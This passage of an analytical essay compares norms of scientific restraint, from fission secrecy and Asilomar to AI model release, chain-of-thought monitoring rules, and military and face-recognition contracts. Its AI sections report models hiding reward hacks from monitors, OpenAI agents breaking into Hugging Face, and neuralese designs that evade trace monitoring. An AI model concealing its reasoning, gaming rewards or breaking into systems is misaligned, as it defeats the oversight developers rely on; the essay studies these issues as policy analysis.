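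Even people who want a norm disagree about where it should begin. Adamala and others would stop before anyone builds a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, because they think it would then be fairly easy to make a living organism. Zhu wants mirror ribosomes because they might produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry does. This disagreement will become more pressing as related work advances, and researchers can bring mirror life closer even while condemning it. In 2026 researchers at Adamala's university reported a synthetic cell, with ordinary handedness, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations.

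### Comparing the four

The table sets the episodes side by side, with the two attempts at secrecy about fission on separate lines because they ended so differently.

| Episode | First to refuse | Who followed | What they gave up | Who could break the norm | What fixed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Szilard | Most groups he approached, but not Paris | Credit for discoveries | Any of several laboratories | The French decision to publish |
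| Fission, 1940 | Szilard | All American groups | Immediate credit | Any author whose editor agreed to print | War and Breit's system |
| Recombinant DNA | Berg | The whole field, as far as anyone knows | Some experiments, for seven months | Any laboratory with the technique | Graded rules tied to funding |
| Genome editing | No single person | Most of the field | Little at first, a possible market now | A skilled laboratory with access to embryos | Undecided: bans hold while investment grows |
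| Mirror life | Esvelt | 37 co-authors, then funders | A research goal at least a decade away | Nobody yet | Undecided: funders refused early |

Fission provides the clearest evidence of people waiting for one another. Fermi accepted a majority decision he disagreed with, the French doubted that others would keep the pact, and Pegram gave up without knowing how much support the pact had. With better information in March 1939, the same people, with the same opinions, might have kept the secret, at least for a while. In the other episodes, little is known about what the refusers would have done if their colleagues had ignored them. These episodes show that scientists can agree to hold back, but they are weak evidence that the agreement spread by tipping.

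Voluntary restraint also didn't have to last long on its own. Journal editors took over from Szilard's letters within months, and the NIH took over from the biologists' moratorium. In genome editing, a court punished the best-known offender. Most of the six features in the previous section favoured these handovers. Physicists and biologists needed journals and grants, so editors and funders could reach nearly everyone. They would have much less influence over an AI company that pays for its own research and publishes little of it.

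A sceptic could object that Asilomar is famous because it worked, and that comparable failures are easy to forget. AI Impacts describes one such failure, a dispute among scientists who search for signals from other civilisations. Around 2005 some of them became enthusiastic about sending messages into space. Others feared attracting hostile attention and asked for a conference first, but their colleagues largely ignored them. In 2007 a committee drafted a principle that an international body should decide whether to send messages, but nobody adopted it. Someone sent a message as recently as 2017.

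Some of the successes followed earlier failures. Szilard proposed a secrecy agreement in 1935, four years before his better-known attempt, but leading British physicists were unenthusiastic about his warnings. Chemists at Purdue University warned about escaped mirror organisms after another team announced the first mirror-image protein in 1992, but synthetic biologists didn't seriously consider the danger for decades. A complete list of attempts would probably show a much lower success rate than these four episodes do. It might also include some successes nobody knows about, since a researcher can drop a dangerous idea without telling anyone.

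The sceptic could add that the refusers gave up little, which is largely true. The payoff formula would predict this, because a small private gain means a low threshold. Those with more to lose behaved differently. In 1939 the French expected to lose credit and funding if they held back, and they published. Companies began to pursue embryo editing once a market looked possible. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they are consistent with Berg's doubts that Asilomar could be repeated where money is involved.

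Yet organisers sometimes made the sacrifice smaller. Breit's plan turned a permanent loss of credit into a delay, and the biologists limited their moratorium to the most worrying experiments and promised a conference to review it. Organisers of an AI norm could copy both methods where researchers mainly want recognition, for instance by registering the date of a discovery that researchers agree not to publish. This would be much harder for a company that delays a model, because nobody can promise to return the customers it loses to a rival in the meantime.

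## Norms about method: releasing models and training on reasoning traces

In 1940, journal editors could hold back fission papers by any American physicist. AI research has no such gatekeepers, because anyone who has trained a model can put its weights online. When OpenAI tried to start a norm of withholding models in 2019, it could do little more than set an example.

### GPT-2 and staged release

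OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. OpenAI published a much smaller version but withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong about this model. But it thought AI researchers would eventually need norms about what to publish, and hoped to start them discussing the question. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

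By then, others had copied it. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained his own version of the full model and would publish it, but he decided not to after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. He argued, mainly with later models in mind, that somebody would one day build a truly dangerous one and that researchers needed accepted safety norms before then. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published a copy that they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to make.

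Leahy's refusal therefore delayed a public copy by about two months at most. Someone else did the work, as Glover's scientist would have predicted. To keep GPT-2 unpublished, everyone with the skill and $50,000 would have had to refuse, and OpenAI couldn't have identified all of them.

When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This helped the case of critics who had accused it of exaggerating the danger. One advantage of trying out a norm on a fairly harmless model is that a breach does little damage. But people who think the first warning was a false alarm may pay less attention to the next one.

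### What became of withholding

OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, and sold access through its own servers instead. Anthropic and Google have done the same with their best models. This looks consistent with the norm OpenAI had hoped for, but these companies make money by selling access, so they would probably withhold their weights even if nobody expected it of them.

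Developers with other interests behaved differently. Leahy himself co-founded EleutherAI, which trained and published language models. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek later released theirs. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, its first since GPT-2. It said its tests had shown that they were not dangerous enough to withhold. OpenAI's release was compatible with a norm against releasing dangerous models, though each developer decides for itself which models are dangerous.

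Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, or six to seven in cyber capabilities, which gives a rough idea of how much delay withholding a model achieves today. The copy of GPT-2 from Brown appeared six months after OpenAI announced the original. The measures differ, but the delay doesn't seem to have grown since 2019, although a leading model now costs far more to train. A delay of a few months doesn't stop a capability from spreading, but it can be useful if somebody uses the time, for instance to repair software flaws that a new model can find.

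### A rule about reasoning traces

A second norm is against training models on their reasoning traces, a practice outsiders can hardly observe. Companies monitor these traces for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't, and training on them can teach the model to hide its intentions.

The traces are worth protecting. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring traces would probably have caught them if it had been running, according to Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. ("Chain of thought", or CoT, is another name for a reasoning trace, and "monitorability" is how well a monitor can tell from it what a model is doing.)

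OpenAI researchers published evidence of the danger in March 2025. That month, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the most forbidden technique". He used the term for training against any method that people use to see what a model is doing, and he advised never doing it.

The rule became milder as it gained more official support. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) called readable traces a fragile opportunity for AI safety. Its 41 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, writing as individuals. They asked developers to measure how well monitors could use a model's traces, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy the model. They did not ask for a ban on supervising a model's reasoning, because they thought a developer might be right to do it if it made the model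 much safer and only slightly harder to monitor, and a firm commitment could prevent this.

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the leading American developers, turned these ideas into recommended norms. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) advises developers, "all else equal", not to train traces to "look nice". It also declines to recommend that companies publish raw traces, since public pressure might lead them to tidy up what the model writes. Other considerations may override any of this advice.

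So within ten months "never" had become "all else equal". The wording may have softened partly to get rival companies to agree, but Korbak and colleagues also had a real reason, since nobody knew whether supervising reasoning might turn out to be valuable. The milder wording makes breaches harder to identify, because a company that trains on traces for what it considers a good reason can say that all else was not equal.

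Later evidence supported the original worry. Google DeepMind analysed a small training run, not part of any product, in which training put pressure on the reasoning traces. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the company's safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model. The model failed to mention 11.2 percent of its reward hacks (cases where it exploited a flaw in how its work was scored) at the start of the run and 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run without this pressure, the rate stayed about the same. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model.

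### Breaking the rule by accident

Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally exposed the reasoning traces of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8 percent of training episodes. The same technical error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had already found a separate error in the training of Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000. It had also exposed the traces of Opus 4, apparently because staff were unsure whether they were supposed to avoid this. Redwood Research, a non-profit, collected these cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which thanked Anthropic for its openness and criticised its procedures.

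Redwood Research suggested that someone who inspected 100 random samples of what the scoring system received would probably have noticed the larger error. If 8 percent of samples are faulty, the chance that 100 of them include at least one faulty sample is 99.98 percent. For the smaller error, the chance is under 1 percent, so Anthropic would have needed an automatic check to catch it. Redwood Research guessed that noticing the problem should have taken someone a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable process to prevent it would have taken a couple of weeks.

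OpenAI found its own breaches by building an automatic detector and running it on past training. In some runs, the AI models that graded another model's work could see its reasoning traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of the training attempts. OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little harm, mainly because its measure of monitorability had stayed fairly steady and seeing the traces had no easily measurable effect on the grades.

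OpenAI showed a draft to outside reviewers before publication. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. He still saw a perhaps 3 percent chance that the models had learned not to mention bad goals or something similarly worrying. Such mentions might be so rare that their disappearance would not affect the monitorability score. To rule this out, outsiders would need to know how much training the models had received, which is commercially sensitive. After the reviewer pointed out missing information, OpenAI answered his most important questions, but he wrote that its account still would not convince a reader who suspected it of cherry-picking evidence.

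Threshold models describe people deciding whether to follow a norm, but nobody at either company seems to have decided to break this one. The private gain was also too small to tempt anyone. The rule failed because it depended on many people who build training tasks, any of whom could expose the traces by mistake. Stronger disapproval would help only if it led companies to invest in detection, as OpenAI did.

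### Is this a working norm?

Anthropic and OpenAI both treated the exposure as a fault that outsiders were entitled to hear about. Their disclosures suggest that they think others expect them to follow the rule, and so are good evidence of what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation.

Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed the breach when they could probably have kept quiet. Suppose a company loses 2 units of reputation by admitting a breach and 10 if it is caught hiding one. Admitting it is the better choice only if the chance of being caught is above 20 percent. Outsiders can hardly see how a company trains its models, so that chance may well be lower unless an employee talks. Anthropic and OpenAI may have feared leaks, or some of their staff may have thought concealment was wrong. Either way, employees who know about the training have a large influence on whether a company discloses a breach.

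In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three such people, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all co-written the 2025 paper. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, says the reasons OpenAI gave them were weak. OpenAI later referred to a larger, unspecified breach of trust, and the Wall Street Journal linked the dismissals to an investigation of leaks. None of these explanations concerns training on traces, but a company that loses researchers who understand the issue may have fewer people who would notice or object to the next breach of the norm against it.

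There is less evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI believes other developers follow the rule. Both have admitted breaches, while dozens of developers that could train on traces have published nothing comparable. Those developers may comply, may not check, or may see no reason to care. It is also unknown whether Anthropic would keep to the rule if its rivals openly dropped it. If it would, the rule is closer to a company policy or a moral conviction than to a social norm.

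The norm of admitting breaches may therefore be better established than the norm against committing them, at least at two companies. Critics can weaken the norm of admitting breaches by treating a company that confesses as worse than one that says nothing. Redwood Research praised the disclosures while criticising the errors, which kept the penalty for honesty fairly low.

Even if every developer followed the norm against training on reasoning traces, the traces might not stay readable. The same review warns activists and companies against focusing too much on direct training, because a model can also pick up bad habits from the outputs of earlier models or from training on its final answers.

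### Promise a result or give up a design?

Traces are most useful when a model can't do a hard task without writing its reasoning down. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the trace to a scratchpad. A model can get only so far in one step of computation, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back for the next step. Some experimental designs let a model carry its reasoning forward as internal numbers, called "neuralese", instead of text. Such a model may produce little readable reasoning even if nobody trains it to conceal anything.

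In August 2026, safety researchers argued online about what companies should promise. Under one proposal, which concerned results, a company would use a model internally only if the model couldn't carry out difficult acts of sabotage without a monitor noticing, even when testers did their best to bring out that ability. The monitor could use any tool the company actually uses, including methods for interpreting a model's internal computation. People who consider readable reasoning traces essential and people who expect better tools to replace them could both accept this standard. If a model failed the test, the company could undo the change that had made the model hard to monitor or improve the monitor.

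Opponents wanted companies to give up the designs themselves. They argued that a test of results starts the dispute after the model is finished, when many people have put years of work into it and the company is eager to use it. Judgements about how hard the testers should try would then tend to favour the model. Starting again with another design would be so expensive that the company would probably settle for a partial repair. Testers also look for misconduct that someone has anticipated, whereas people who read traces can notice things nobody was looking for.

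Supporters of the results test replied that it is easier to stop a design once there is evidence that it does harm. That is true if the evidence comes in time. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the length of task a model can do without writing anything down doubles with each generation under the usual design and grows by a factor of 2.5 under a new one. After one generation the new design is 25 percent ahead, which testers might dismiss as noise. After four it is ahead by a factor of 2.4, and the company has built its whole product line on it. A design could therefore pass every early test and still be the wrong choice.

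### The dispute over Astra

Weeks later, on 1 September, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model reused some of its layers to do more computation before writing each word. Hashim quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who said that if true this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said they had limited how far Astra used the technique. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design.

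OpenAI's safety documentation confirmed "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra could do many more tasks without a reasoning trace, and it was better at controlling what its traces contained. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI attributed this to greater capability and denied that either Astra's design or direct pressure on the traces was responsible.

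Some outside analysis makes this plausible. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress a reasoning trace. A model that reuses layers may need to write less, but so may a larger model. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that better basic training and some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without a trace. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as it scales them up.

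Both sides of the August argument can find support here. If OpenAI is right about the cause, a promise to give up a design would not have kept Astra readable, while a promise about results would at least have applied to it. But OpenAI released the model after finding the decline, roughly as opponents of a results test had predicted a company would do with a finished product.

OpenAI had not clearly broken the norm its own researchers had helped to write. The 2025 paper, which Pachocki co-wrote, suggested that developers consider whether to go ahead with a design that makes traces hard to monitor and, if they deploy it, document their decision. The Forum's brief was somewhat stricter and recommended preferring designs that need written traces for long reasoning until other tools could provide similar insight, but again only if all else was equal. A company that gains a great deal of capability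 from a design can easily argue that all else is not equal.

### Where to draw the line

People who want to forbid neuralese have to define it, and *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* compares two ways of doing so. A categorical rule would forbid any design that feeds a model's reasoning back into it in a form other than text. A threshold rule would limit the number of computing steps a model can take before it produces text.

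Many technical experts prefer the threshold because it is closer to what makes a model hard to monitor. A model that runs through 128 layers eight times takes 1,024 steps, and it is not obviously harder to monitor than a model with 1,024 separate layers. But nobody had agreed on a number before Astra appeared, and the essay argues that a threshold without a number isn't a limit. Companies also don't publish how many layers their leading models have.

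The essay defends the categorical rule by comparing it to the taboo on nuclear weapons. The smallest nuclear bombs are weaker than the largest conventional ones, so a rule about explosive power might seem more logical. But once countries accepted small nuclear bombs, they would have no natural point at which to ban larger ones. Doping rules in sport are a compromise. They forbid doping as a category and use numerical limits in drug tests only as evidence of it, so an athlete who passes every test can still be guilty.

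This compromise would suit reasoning traces fairly well, because rivals would know the rule even while they argued about measurements. Its weakness, which Astra may have exposed, is that ordinary models also do more reasoning without text as they improve, so companies could follow the rule for years while traces became less and less informative.

### Asking for information first

Two other proposals ask companies for information instead of promises about designs or results. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (10 September 2026) has three parts. Companies would report how much computation their models can do without producing anything readable, and outsiders would verify the figure. Companies would also let outside experts review their evidence about monitorability and run further experiments, perhaps every six months. Finally, they would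 publish a policy on how they weigh performance against monitorability when they choose a design.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that only the company uses. Including prototypes partly answers the objection that evidence arrives too late, since a company loses less by abandoning a prototype than a finished product. Verifiers could interview employees and might not need to see the secret design. Employees would also have a way to report false statements to the verifiers.

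Davies and another colleague, Oliver Guest, had already proposed in July that companies disclose five things. Davies and Bearman kept the list largely unchanged when they updated the proposal in November:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw traces and the relevant details of the design
- how easily a person can read the traces
- how well they reflect the model's actual reasoning
- how often harmful conduct gets past the monitor
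- how much the traces help a monitor that can already see the model's actions

The update reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October. All three reported fully on the last item and only partly on the other four. The companies also used different tests, so readers can't easily tell whose models are easiest to monitor.

Davies and Bearman expect disclosure to help with the problem of companies waiting for one another. Most developers seem to value readable traces, but each may hesitate to give up performance for them without some assurance that its rivals will too. In Bicchieri's terms, comparable figures would give each company reason to believe that the others follow the rule. But the figures could also weaken that belief, if they showed a company that had kept its own traces readable that every rival's were becoming less so.

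Davies and Bearman acknowledge that publicity may not be enough, since OpenAI reported Astra's decline, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue more firmly that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. If a law required this, companies would not have to guess what their rivals were giving up.

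By December 2026 the companies' own statements still left them considerable freedom. Anthropic had said in October that it would "generally seek" to tell outside evaluators about a model's design if this was highly relevant to assessing risk, but warned that such information could leak. Google DeepMind had said that it might let evaluators see raw traces for a specific purpose, and had described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors but still legible. OpenAI had its detector for accidental training on traces, and its researchers had said that they limited the new technique in Astra. None of these statements commits a company to forgo a design, or to withhold a model whose traces fall below a stated level of readability. A rival deciding whether to hold back would therefore learn something from them about what the companies disclose, but very little about which designs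 or releases they would forgo.

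## Norms about use: weapons, surveillance and face recognition

Customers, often governments, can push back against norms on weapons and surveillance systems, whereas nobody outside an AI company asks it to train on reasoning traces. If a supplier refuses a government, the government can sign a contract with another supplier and sometimes punish the one that refused.

The harm is easier to picture too. A wrongly arrested man can be identified and can speak to reporters, which helps anyone trying to persuade engineers to refuse. But the model that helps choose a target can also summarise maintenance records, so a supplier can't avoid the harmful use simply by not building the model. The supplier has to write limits into the contract or the software and then check whether the customer respects them.

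### What the weapons letters asked of their signatories

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The thousands of AI and robotics researchers who signed it called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, but they did not pledge to refuse work on such weapons themselves.

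The institute's pledge of July 2018 went further. About 2,400 individuals and 160 organisations promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The signatories included Google DeepMind, its head Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk. Their promise didn't depend on how many others signed, so they were declaring themselves a committed minority. But most of them had no plans to build such weapons, and the large arms manufacturers didn't sign. The pledge therefore gives little evidence of whether refusal can spread to people who would lose business by it.

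A dispute in South Korea earlier that year is better evidence of influence. More than 50 international researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading technical university, because it had opened an AI laboratory with an arms company. Within days, the university's president pledged that KAIST would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and the researchers ended the boycott. KAIST gave up little by making this pledge, since it denied ever having planned such weapons. Losing foreign collaborators would have hurt it.

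### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. After Google's part in it became public in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war, and roughly a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later it published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but allowed other work for the military.

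The signatories made up just under 5 percent of the workforce, far below the 25 percent in the naming game. But a few executives could end the contract for everyone, so the signatories didn't need to tip their colleagues. Google also had little to gain from the contract, and it risked losing AI specialists who were hard to replace. Leaked emails suggested that it hoped the work would eventually bring in $250 million a year, about 0.2 percent of its revenue at the time.

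Google's decision had more influence on employees at other companies than on the companies themselves. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. Microsoft and Amazon kept competing, and their heads publicly defended working with the military. When Microsoft employees protested in 2019 against supplying headsets to the army, the company kept the contract. Maven also continued. Palantir, a data company that specialises in government work, became its best-known contractor, and in 2024 it won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million.

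Google's restraint lasted until 4 February 2025, when it removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. He hadn't necessarily broken his 2018 pledge, which covered a narrower set of weapons than Google's principles had.

By then Google's rivals had already moved the same way. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, Meta had opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November, and Anthropic had arranged with Palantir to supply Claude to them. The war in Ukraine and rivalry with China affected all these companies at once, so they could have made the same changes without watching one another, even though the sequence looks like a norm unravelling.

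### Two exceptions in a contract

By July 2025 the Pentagon had hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Two months later it told Anthropic that it wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's later court petition (summarised in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

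On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his reasons for keeping the company's restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that AI could assemble them into a complete picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered today's AI too unreliable for them, but he thought they might one day prove critical for defence and offered to help improve them.

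Better models would therefore affect the two exceptions differently. They would weaken the objection to autonomous weapons, just as better tools weakened the rule against editing embryos before it was safe. But they would strengthen the objection to surveillance, because they would make surveillance more effective.

DW quoted the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was so, the dispute was about who should decide how the military could use Claude, and the Pentagon insisted that the law was a sufficient limit. Amodei refused its demands even though it threatened to remove Claude from its systems, declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and use emergency powers to force the company to remove its safeguards.

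### What the rivals did

Google and OpenAI employees responded quickly with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their leaders to keep refusing what Anthropic had refused. It said the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*). The signatories were trying to create common knowledge. More than 200 had signed by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder reported that more than 100 people working on AI at Google also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had voiced support for Anthropic's position.

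But researchers who know where their colleagues stand may not know where those colleagues' employers stand. On 27 February, hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claimed the same two red lines as Anthropic and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. It had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and it opposed declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk.

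OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows "all lawful purposes". It forbids using the AI to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI argued that there was further protection because its models would run only in the cloud, under its own safety systems, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. It also said the contract set today's laws and policies as the standard, even if the government later relaxed them. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that the promised protections might not exist. Amodei called the deal "safety theater" in an internal memo, and apologised for the tone after the memo leaked.

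Anthropic's refusal probably improved the surveillance terms that OpenAI accepted. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Amodei had objected to the gap this clause addresses four days earlier. The clause covers only intentional surveillance, and outsiders can't see how the military uses a classified system, but it is more specific than the contract OpenAI first announced.

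At the end of April, more than 560 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. They included over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers. The employees argued that nobody at Google could know what the military did with a model on an isolated network. That same week, Google reportedly agreed to let its AI be used for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks*.

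The 2018 protest drew about seven times as many signatures when the company was less than half the size. The later organisers may have had less time, and employees had more to fear because Google had dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins over a contract with Israel. Google also no longer had a published rule that they could appeal to.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with tech companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) lists eight companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, while Noury's *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (2026) lists seven, leaving out Oracle. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the Pentagon had lined up several suppliers after learning that one company "didn't really want to work with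 us in the way we wanted", according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). The refusal had made the Pentagon less dependent on any one company, so the next supplier to refuse would have less leverage.

Newsmax reported that at least one of the new agreements called for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously. Michael told CNBC that guardrails were negotiable with each company. The Pentagon could apparently accept wording close to Anthropic's as long as the supplier didn't claim the right to enforce it against a lawful order.

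### When the customer punishes refusal

In this case a customer punished the company that kept a norm, whereas in most of the earlier examples people who broke a norm risked punishment from those who kept it. The Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on 4 March, under two laws. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said this affected only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a much broader restriction that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

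In the payoff formula, the effect of a penalty depends on whether it shrinks as more companies refuse. With *a* at 3 and *b* and *c* at 1, a company refuses once half of the others do. A fixed penalty of 2 units on every refuser raises that threshold to 100 percent. If the penalty shrinks in proportion as more companies refuse, because the Pentagon can't blacklist all its suppliers, the threshold rises only to 67 percent. The employees' letter rested on the hope that companies would be safer refusing together. OpenAI signed within hours, which made it much easier for the Pentagon to isolate Anthropic, though OpenAI said it signed partly to calm the dispute.

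The courts split over the punishment. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations and blocked Hegseth's wider order. She held that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude but not to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticising it in public, a distinction explained in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's fear that an overly constrained model could shut down in the middle of an operation.

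The judges in the majority didn't question Anthropic's motives. They said the label turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the same reading could cover every government contractor. If so, any supplier that builds limits into its model now has to consider the risk of being labelled, even if it has never quarrelled with the Pentagon in public. Limits inside the model seem to bother the military too, since it had sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records that Biddle (2026) describes in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

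Anthropic asked for the rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Meanwhile, the designation remained in force, though it didn't stop other federal agencies from using Claude.

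On 20 November Michael said on television that Anthropic was still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks, in which he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management software. Those limits are much wider than the two exceptions Anthropic says it insisted on, so the two sides still disagreed about what Anthropic had refused.

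Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, a figure no court has confirmed. The company still listed its shares on 19 November, and they closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price before falling back the next morning. Anthropic evidently survived refusing the Pentagon, but it has plenty of other customers, so its example offers little reassurance to a smaller supplier that depends on military contracts.

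### Four days in June 2020

Efforts to restrict face recognition had a more promising start. Researchers had shown in 2018 that commercial systems misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men, and civil-liberties groups had campaigned against selling such systems to the police. On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the United States. Three large suppliers then announced changes within four days of one another.

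| Company | Date | What it promised | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 8 June 2020 | To stop offering general-purpose face recognition and analysis software | In 2023 it took a British government contract for a biometric system that included face matching, and said this was not general-purpose |
| Amazon | 10 June 2020 | To suspend police use of its Rekognition face recognition for one year, with exceptions for groups seeking missing children and trafficking victims | In May 2021 it extended the suspension until further notice |
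| Microsoft | 11 June 2020 | Not to sell face recognition to American police departments until a national law governed it | In 2024 it also barred American police from using the OpenAI models it resells for face recognition |

The timing suggests that IBM's decision influenced Amazon's, and that both influenced Microsoft's. Amazon had resisted employees, shareholders and campaigners for two years, then changed its policy two days after IBM did. But when Google announced in December 2018 that it would not yet sell general-purpose face recognition, none of the three followed. The obvious difference this time was the protests, which put pressure on all three companies at once, so each might have acted without the others. IBM's announcement may still have determined the week in which Amazon acted.

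The sacrifices were also unequal. IBM left a business in which it was a minor competitor. Microsoft said it wasn't selling to police departments, although emails published a few days later by the American Civil Liberties Union showed it had earlier tried to interest the Drug Enforcement Administration. Amazon gave up the most, though it had few publicly known police customers. As with GPT-2, companies adopted the norm most easily where it fit their existing business.

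### Who supplied the police instead

Most American police forces didn't buy face recognition from IBM, Amazon or Microsoft. Specialists such as NEC and Idemia had sold it to them for years. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched his driving-licence photo to a blurred image of someone else. It came from DataWorks Plus, a small company that used algorithms from NEC and Rank One. Williams would probably still have been arrested if IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had all withdrawn years earlier.

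Clearview AI, a start-up that had copied billions of photos from websites without asking the people in them, publicly recommitted to selling to police after the withdrawals. In 2023 its chief executive told the BBC that American police had run nearly a million searches with its software. No independent source has confirmed that figure, and he had an interest in reporting a large one. There is no good evidence that police who lost access to Rekognition switched to Clearview, which was already growing before June 2020.

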